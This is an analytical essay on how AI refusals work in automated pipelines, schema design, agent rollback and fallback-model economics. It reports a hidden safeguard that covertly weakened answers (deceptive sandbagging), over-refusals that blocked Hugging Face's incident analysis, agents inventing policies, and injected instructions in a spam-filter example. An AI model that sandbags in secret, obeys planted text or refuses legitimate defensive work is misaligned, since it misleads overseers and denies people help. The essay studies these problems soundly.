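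Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its rule on declining and approves of it. Under this rule, if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is holding back. It shouldn't be "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying it is the best available. Claude can keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". Less than five months later, the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would have weakened answers in much the same way that the rule forbids Claude from doing on its own.

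Neither Anthropic's rule nor OpenAI's ranking specifies a form of refusal that a program could detect, so a model can be open about refusing in a sentence that no person ever reads. OpenAI does list "programmatic use" among the Spec's standards of competence, and one of the Spec's examples comes close to the problem. A developer asks for code in another programming language and wants only valid code back. The model should make a reasonable assumption about where the code will run, instead of asking, and record it in a comment, which a person can read and the computer ignores.

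Both documents describe goals. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### Declining inside a fixed format

JSON, a format many programs use to exchange data, has no comments, so a model can't use one to decline. Suppose the nightly job asks for JSON with two fields, `severity` and `summary`, and the model is unwilling to process a report.

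| The model's reply | What the script does | What the database gets |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence declining the task | Fails to read it as JSON | Nothing, or a default value |
| Valid JSON with invented values | Accepts it | A false label |
| Valid JSON with the status `declined` and no label | Accepts it and passes the report to a person | A recorded refusal |

If the refusal sentence crashes the script at report 4,000, the other 6,000 reports have no labels in the morning. The invented label is still worse, because it causes no error. The refusal also ranks higher under the Spec, since a model that writes "low" for a report it declined to assess is giving a false answer.

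The third reply works best, but the developer's schema has to allow it. OpenAI's Structured Outputs can return a refusal outside the schema, though the forum tests from 2024 suggest that developers shouldn't rely on this alone. OpenAI requires the model to fill every field in the schema and add no others, so the developer has to add the `status` field and allow `severity` to be null (empty).

The schema should also list `status` before `severity`. The model writes the fields in the order the schema lists them, so if `severity` came first, the model would have to choose a label before reaching the field where it could decline.

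In a stricter design, a single field, `result`, contains either a label and summary or a refusal and a short reason, so a reply can't be both "declined" and "critical". OpenAI allows such alternatives inside a field but not at the top level of a schema.

The schema should also separate refusals from other empty results, for example by returning `no_data` instead of `declined` when there is nothing to extract. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer wanted GPT-4o to "refuse" in that case. But if a blank photograph and a photograph of a weapon both produce `declined`, nobody can tell how often the model is refusing.

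A model given an easy way to decline may use it too often, perhaps for reports that are only confusing. The developer can check for this by running a few hundred ordinary reports with and without the extra status and comparing the results.

Some refusals happen because the model mistakes data for a request. Under the Spec, quoted text carries no authority, so the model should treat any instructions inside it as information. In one example, a spam filter that may answer only "YES" or "NO" reads a comment that promotes a cryptocurrency and tells language models it isn't spam. The filter should still answer "YES". If someone pastes a request for ransomware into the incident form, the model should label the report rather than write the ransomware, and it has little reason to refuse to do so.

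The developer can help by marking where the report begins and ends. OpenAI recommends putting such material in a special block for untrusted text where one is available, or in a structured format such as JSON. If the script pastes the report after its instructions, the model must infer which words came from the developer.

### Stopping halfway through a task

When a model refuses to label an item, the database is missing one label, but an agent that stops halfway through a task can leave a system in a worse state than if it had never started.

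Suppose the company asks an agent to move 40 files of incident reports to a new system, switch the alert program over and delete the old copies. The agent switches the alert program first, converts 12 files, then finds malicious code in the thirteenth and declines to continue. The alert program now reads only the new system, so it won't wake anyone for critical reports in the other 28 files.

The Spec's guidance on side effects covers most of what the agent should have done, although it concerns failed plans and sudden shutdowns more than refusals. An agent should prefer steps it can easily reverse, make a backup before any step it can't, try a dry run, and document its actions and how to undo them. The agent could have looked through all 40 files before changing anything, so that if it was going to decline, it could do so while the old system was still working.

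The agent also may not have to abandon the whole job. Under the Spec, a model that can't follow one instruction should generally say so and carry on with the rest. The agent could skip the thirteenth file and convert the other 27, as long as it leaves the old copy in place and reports that the file is missing from the new system.

If the agent does stop, its report should name the step it declined, give a broad reason, list the files it changed and those it didn't, and explain how to undo the changes. Most urgently, it should warn that the alert program is now reading an incomplete system. A program needs the same information in a form it can parse, with an overall status other than "success". Command-line programs, for example, return a number called an exit code when they finish, and zero means success. If the agent writes a careful explanation but its software exits with zero, the next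 program may delete the old files.

The agent should leave the old files and the backup alone and, if it can do so safely, switch the alert program back. But undoing work has risks, because an employee may have edited one of the converted files in the meantime, and sent emails can't be taken back. If the agent isn't sure that a reversal is safe, it should stop and leave a clear record. The Spec requires approval for anything outside the agreed scope of the task, which could include an improvised clean-up.

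A classifier refusal is harder to handle, because it may cut the model off before it can write a final report. The agent therefore has to record each change as it makes it, so that the software around the model can produce the report. If several agents share the job, that software should also stop the others, because one might delete the original of a file that another declined to convert.

### When a refusal is the input

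In a longer pipeline, a model's input may include another model's refusal. Suppose a model writes a weekly safety report from 50 summaries, and two of the summaries read "I can't help with that". The model should base the report on the other 48 and mention that two are missing. It shouldn't refuse to write the report, and it shouldn't write that two employees declined to comment.

The Spec supports this, at least for OpenAI's models. Tool outputs carry no authority by default, and even a model's own earlier messages shouldn't change how it interprets higher-level rules. The second model should therefore treat an earlier refusal as evidence that a step failed, not as an order to refuse, and should pass that evidence on.

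There is less evidence about what models do. A refusal or a blank can distort a later step, as happened with the bias judges that Kashif and colleagues tested and the agents that made up policies to explain empty tool results. Neither experiment tested whether reading a refusal makes a model more likely to refuse. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving a model the same reports with and without an earlier model's refusal attached.

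### Safe completions

OpenAI has been trying to make flat refusals less common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that judges the safety of the answer instead of the intent behind the request. The older method taught a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. This works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, because the wording doesn't reveal the purpose.

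The new training has two stages. The model first learns from examples that reason through OpenAI's written policies. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer the model writes is scored. Unsafe content lowers the score in proportion to its severity. Helpfulness raises the score, whether the model does the task or helps indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safe alternative.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model declines but offers to explain how to appeal to the insurer. In another, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, and the model declines to give weapon instructions but describes in general terms how engineers plan remote activation in fields such as robotics.

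OpenAI's researchers compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with the older o3, and also ran controlled experiments. They report that the new method made models safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and substantially increased helpfulness. It did better in both human and automated evaluations. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training. Independent tests would be more convincing than a company's tests of its own method.

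OpenAI changed the Spec's refusal style to safe completion on 12 September 2025, though the Spec still recommends a flat refusal when the intent is clearly malicious. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and alternatives. This may suit automated callers better than safe completion, since the model still declines.

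A person can see that an answer about robotics isn't the one they asked for, but a program may not. Suppose a company's refusal detector catches 96% of flat refusals but only half of partial answers. Out of 300 flat refusals, it misses 12. If new training turns 200 of the 300 into partial answers, it misses 4 flat refusals and 100 partial answers. These rates are invented, but a detector could easily do worse on partial answers, since even researchers disagree about whether a reply that declines a request and then offers general advice counts as a refusal.

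How much this matters depends on the task. A summary that describes a threatening letter without quoting it may be all the company needs, and is much more useful than a refusal. A one-word label leaves no room for a partial answer. But suppose the script asks for the names of the chemicals in a leak, and the model writes "industrial solvents". A second program that looks up first-aid instructions by chemical name will find nothing, or possibly instructions for the wrong substance.

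A partial answer is part refusal and part answer, which existing signals don't handle well. OpenAI's sample code, for example, reads the refusal if there is one and otherwise reads the answer. The developer could add a field called `complete` and another for what the model left out, though this again depends on the model filling them in honestly. The objection is a good reason to label partial answers, but a weak reason to return to flat refusals, since many pipelines miss those too.

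### Should a model refuse less, or more, when nobody is reading?

A person who gets a mistaken refusal can explain the request and try again, which might take a minute. In a pipeline, the same mistake might stop a job for the night or drop a critical report. This suggests that a model should refuse less often when no person is present.

On the other hand, a model has reasons to refuse more often when its reader may be a program. A program may act on a dangerous or incorrect answer at once and repeat the mistake thousands of times, whereas a person might notice the problem before acting. Automation also makes deliberate misuse easier.

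The two arguments can be combined in one calculation. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request, and C the damage from refusing a harmless one. Refusing does less expected damage than answering when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H). If C is 1 and H is 99, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1%. If the absence of a human reader makes a mistaken refusal ten times as damaging, the threshold rises to about 9%. If it also makes a harmful answer ten times as damaging, the threshold returns to 1%.

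The absence of a person doesn't settle whether the model should refuse. The type of task probably matters more. A one-word severity label gives almost no help to someone who wants malware, so H is tiny and the model should almost never refuse to give one, whereas working malware is dangerous whether or not a person reads the output.

The company can also lower C without changing the model's threshold. If the script recognises refusals and sends those reports to an employee, a mistaken refusal adds only a few minutes of work. Much of the argument for leniency towards programs therefore supports making refusals detectable by programs instead.

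A special refusal threshold for pipelines would be hard to apply anyway, because the model can't check whether its reader is a person or a program. If models were more lenient with pipelines, anyone who wanted malware could add "this is an automated job" to the request. Stricter treatment would give honest developers a reason to make their scripts sound like people.

Rules that protect the reader are a harder case. Under the Spec, a model should respond with support and crisis contacts when someone describes suicidal thoughts. If a charity uses a model to sort incoming messages by urgency, comforting words in the urgency column help nobody and could hide the message from staff. But if the model wrongly decides that it is talking to a program, a person in danger may receive only the word "high". Unless the developer has made the task clear, it is safer for the model to assume that a person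 might be reading.

The case for extra caution is strongest for actions. An agent that deletes files at night has nobody to stop it, so it should be more certain before an irreversible step than it would need to be with someone watching. Similarly, under the Spec, a model in a test or simulation should assume that its actions have real effects unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

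## What is a refusal worth if another model will answer?

Even a well-designed refusal, with a machine-readable status and no half-finished work, may change very little. If a script or gateway sends the request to another model that answers it, the caller still gets help.

A sceptical argument about refusals in general is that a request fails only if every model the caller tries refuses it, so the outcome depends on the most permissive one. The other companies' safety training then seems wasted, yet it still causes false positives for honest customers.

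The argument is right about how often a request gets stopped, but it depends on every answer being equally useful. A weaker model's answer may be much less useful to someone planning harm.

### A calculation with three models

Suppose a caller sends a harmful request to three models in turn and stops at the first answer. With invented numbers, a strong model refuses with probability 0.9, and its answer would give the caller 1 unit of help. A mid-level model refuses with probability 0.6 and would give 0.5 units. A weak model refuses with probability 0.1 and would give 0.2 units. Each model refuses or answers independently of the others.

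All three refuse with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054, so the request is stopped only 5.4% of the time. The expected help is the chance of reaching each model's answer multiplied by what that answer is worth:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.38

Without refusals, the strong model would have given 1 unit of help every time. The refusals therefore reduce the expected help by about 62%, even though the caller nearly always gets an answer. If the caller had given up after the first refusal, the expected help would have been 0.1 units.

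The result depends on the assumptions that the models refuse independently and differ a lot in ability. The models might instead react to the same features of a request. In the extreme case, the strong model would refuse everything the middling one refuses, and the middling one would refuse everything the weak one does. If the models are nearly equal in ability, with answers worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the refusals achieve much less.

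| What the caller does | Value of the three answers | Request stopped | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first refusal | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Tries all three, independent refusals | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.4% | 0.38 |
| Tries all three, maximum overlap | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 10% | 0.35 |
| Tries all three, independent refusals | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 5.4% | 0.81 |
| Tries all three, maximum overlap | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 10% | 0.77 |

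Overlap between the two models' refusals nearly doubles the share of requests stopped, but that share can't exceed the weak model's own refusal rate of 10%. Overlap hardly changes the expected help, which depends far more on the gap in ability between the models.

In the original example, when the strong model refuses, the caller loses 1 unit and can expect to get about 0.31 back from the other two models, so the refusal prevents 0.69. With the smaller gap in ability, it prevents only 0.21. A refusal by the weak model prevents 0.2 in the original example, because no model comes after it. Whether a request gets stopped depends mostly on the most permissive model, but the strong model's refusals still prevent the most harm.

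Averages can mislead when the caller needs something that either works or doesn't, such as a program that breaks into a computer. If only the strong model's answer is good enough, the caller succeeds 10% of the time. This rises to 46% if the middling model's answer is also good enough, and to 94.6% if the weak model's is too, in which case the sceptic is nearly right.

### Do models refuse the same requests?

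Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 97 harmful requests. Each model wrote refusals to between 70.1% and 95.9% of them. If the refusals were independent, about 34% of the requests would get a refusal from all six models. With as much overlap as possible, 70.1% would. Both figures are probably too low, because safety filters blocked some other requests. A caller who could use only these six models would be stopped much more often than the caller in the invented example.

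Some evidence suggests that refusals overlap by topic. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared how models respond when being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and found that all of them refused more on certain sensitive topics. But the companies also differed, and Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than the other models, which the researchers attributed to its classifiers. The study used scenarios chosen because the models disagreed strongly on them, so it probably understates how much refusals overlap on ordinary harmful requests.

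Adding one permissive model makes most of this overlap irrelevant. For cybersecurity, such models are easy to find among open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a system. Its safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models used for comparison.

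Stricter training wouldn't fully solve this, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. For a determined caller with the right hardware, the last model on the list may therefore refuse almost nothing. The effect of the other models' refusals then depends almost entirely on how capable that last model is.

### How far behind are the substitutes?

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's general capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

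In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that the narrower gap didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps made in April by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

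By October, open models had come close to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. But the best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

In the newest general estimate, from 3 December, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

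| Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Type of test | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Average of the leaders since January | General | 4 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

These tests differ too much to show a trend, but the gap in cybersecurity looks wider than the general one. The result also depends on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure rose to 93 simply because 29 days passed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap could widen to up to nine months, because Chinese companies now find it harder to rent advanced chips and to train on the outputs of Western models,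 though previous gaps have closed quickly.

The number of months between the release of the strongest closed models and the arrival of similar abilities without the same safeguards shows roughly how long refusals can keep today's best help scarce. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Security teams with access to the closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses.

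The calculation also depends on how useful the substitute is today. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the answer varies a lot with the measure. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, then the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading US models whose system-level safeguards had been switched off for the test.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the strongest US models completed 28.5. By that measure, its help was worth about 0.6 of theirs. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two most reliable closed models, which makes its help worth about 0.15 of theirs. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked. The strongest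 US models did so for 20 flaws on average, so Kimi K3's help was worth nothing by this measure.

If the strongest US models had refused, an attacker who needed such an exploit in July would therefore have lost a great deal, while one who only needed help with the early steps of an attack would have lost much less. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the institutes called their results preliminary.

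A model can be well behind the strongest models and still be good enough for a dangerous task. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix reveals a lot about the flaw it repairs. But refusals by stronger models would have prevented little here, since the weaker model could do the task.

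People can also combine models to finish tasks that each model would refuse alone, so comparing models one at a time may understate what a caller can get.

### What else a refusal can do

Refusals can also make harmful work slower and more expensive. A person who gets a refusal has to find another model, perhaps open a new account, and send the request again. A gateway that already has a list of models can make the same switch automatically in seconds, so the refusal causes almost no delay.

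Someone refused by an expensive model may even pay less per attempt with a substitute. At advertised prices, a long attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model didn't get as far. The institute used other hosts for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed. The extra cost of switching comes mainly from failed attempts, and from hardware if the caller wants to run a large model privately.

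Delay also tends to hurt honest people more in an emergency. An attacker can choose and test a permissive model weeks in advance, while a defender may discover during a break-in that their usual model refuses to help.

A refusal can leave a record, since the provider may store the request and count it towards the account-level measures that respond to suspicious traffic. This can happen even in a fully automated pipeline, because nobody has to be watching at the time. But the record covers only the refused attempt. If the caller then moves to an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody outside sees what happens next.

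A record of a refusal is useful only if something eventually acts on it. Suppose two of the 300 refused reports in the nightly job were requests for ransomware that someone had pasted into the incident form. A fallback model can safely label them, but the company would want to know that someone with access to its form is asking for ransomware, and the refusals may be the only sign. If the script stores the fallback's labels and discards the refusals, the company loses that warning.

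The script could keep the warning by saving refusals with their categories and flagging unusual groups, such as several `cyber` refusals from one site in a week. The warning depends on a person more than a refusal's other effects do, because someone eventually has to read what the script flags.

Finally, a refusal keeps the refusing party from taking part. If a model declines to write malware and another model writes it a second later, the first model and its provider still didn't write it, whether or not anyone noticed the refusal. People disagree sharply about whether not taking part has moral value on its own.

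### When the refusal was a mistake

Fallback is a different matter when the caller has a legitimate reason to ask. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

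The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the attack timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no attacker data or credentials left the company during the analysis. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

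The case shows the harm a mistaken refusal can do, and how much of that harm a substitute model can prevent. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it didn't know which model the attackers had used, but it pointed out that no usage policy had restrained them while safeguards were blocking its own investigation. It also wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A single incident can't show how often such safeguards stop attackers, and attackers don't publish reports when they are stopped.

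For an easy honest task, fallback can restore nearly all the value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three models from the earlier example refuse harmless incident reports with probability 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. Severity labels are easy to assign, so the models' answers are close in value, at 1, 0.95 and 0.9. If the company stops at the first refusal, it gets 0.70 of the value on average. If it tries all three models, it gets 0.98.

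For the person making the harmful request, the same list of models restored less than a third of what was lost to the strong model's refusals. The difference comes from how hard each task is, because no model on the list can distinguish honest requests from harmful ones. The fallback models would do an easy harmful task, such as writing a threatening letter, almost as well as the strong model, but they might do much worse on a hard honest task. Hugging Face was fortunate that an open-weight model was good enough to read its logs.

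A company that wants a fallback for wrongly refused requests may be able to find a model that still refuses harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Refusal rates on harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models complied with almost no harmful requests. Llama-3-8B, for example, complied with 0.30% of the harmful requests and refused 11.12% of the harmless ones.

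This suggests that a company can look for a model that does well on both. But some of the models are small and fairly old, and the results come from standard test questions, so the company would still have to test candidates on its own reports.

Disagreement between models may also help to find mistaken refusals. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found some clear cases among the scenarios that divided the models. If one model refuses to label a report and two others label it, it is reasonable to guess that the refusal was a mistake. But a harmful request sent to one strict model and two lax ones would produce the same pattern, so the company should treat the disagreement as a reason to have someone look at the report.

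### Judging by outcomes

People who judge refusals by their outcomes ask how much harm a refusal prevents and how much good it blocks. They need not accept the sceptic's conclusion, and they can disagree completely about the facts.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes two people who disagree about whether easy access to a capable model that answers is good for security. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that it is, because the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing powerful models openly, calls this overstated. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

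Their dispute is largely about speed. If defenders can use a new model as quickly as attackers can, a refusal that both can get around does little good and some harm. If defenders need months to update their systems, a refusal is valuable if it holds back the strongest help for even part of that time. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue, since the defenders there moved fast. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computers and specialists, which most hospitals lack.

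Someone who judges by outcomes must also choose between assessing a single request and assessing a general policy. For a single request, a provider might answer because a rival's model will answer anyway, but if every provider reasons this way, no model refuses. In the three-model example, if the company behind the weak model raises that model's refusal rate from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of harmful requests stopped rises from 5.4% to 32.4%. That gain is possible only because the other two models already refuse most of these requests. A provider's refusals may therefore be worth more than they seem today if rivals are likely to become stricter, and less if the permissive model is an open-weight one that nobody can recall.

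### Judging by participation

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed almost the same problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, a chemist called George needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will do the research with more enthusiasm. If only outcomes matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams doubted this was the right answer, because it ignores the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves rather than for what others do.

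In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their contribution made a difference. If that principle applies to AI companies, a provider that knowingly lets its model write ransomware shares responsibility for the attack, even if an open-weight model would have written the same program.

Kutz's principle depends on intention, and a provider that answers what looks like an honest request for help with a security log hasn't intentionally joined an attack, even if the customer lied. The argument from participation therefore supports refusing clearly harmful requests, but it offers much less support for broad filters that also block people like the investigators at Hugging Face.

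It is also unclear who would be participating. Williams and Kutz wrote about people, and nobody has settled whether a model can be responsible for anything. Anthropic does ask Claude in its constitution to act as a conscientious objector, which is language about participation. The people who train and sell a model can be responsible, so the argument can apply to them whether or not the model is responsible for anything.

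When Anthropic passes a refused request from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic is still providing the help, just through a weaker model. A provider can defend the outcome of that arrangement by pointing to the weaker model's limited ability to cause harm, but it can't claim to have stayed out of the task. When a gateway sends the request to another company instead, the first provider has stayed out, but the gateway's operator has taken part, and so has the developer who wrote the list of models, perhaps months earlier and without thinking about refusals.

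The two ways of judging usually agree about the strongest models, since refusing denies the user a lot of help and keeps the provider from taking part in the harm. They disagree most about a weaker model with many equally good rivals, such as one asked for a threatening letter that any of 20 other models would write. If only outcomes count, the provider could drop the safeguard and avoid its expense and false positives, unless it expects its refusal to lead the other 20 to refuse too. Under Kutz's principle, the model should still refuse.
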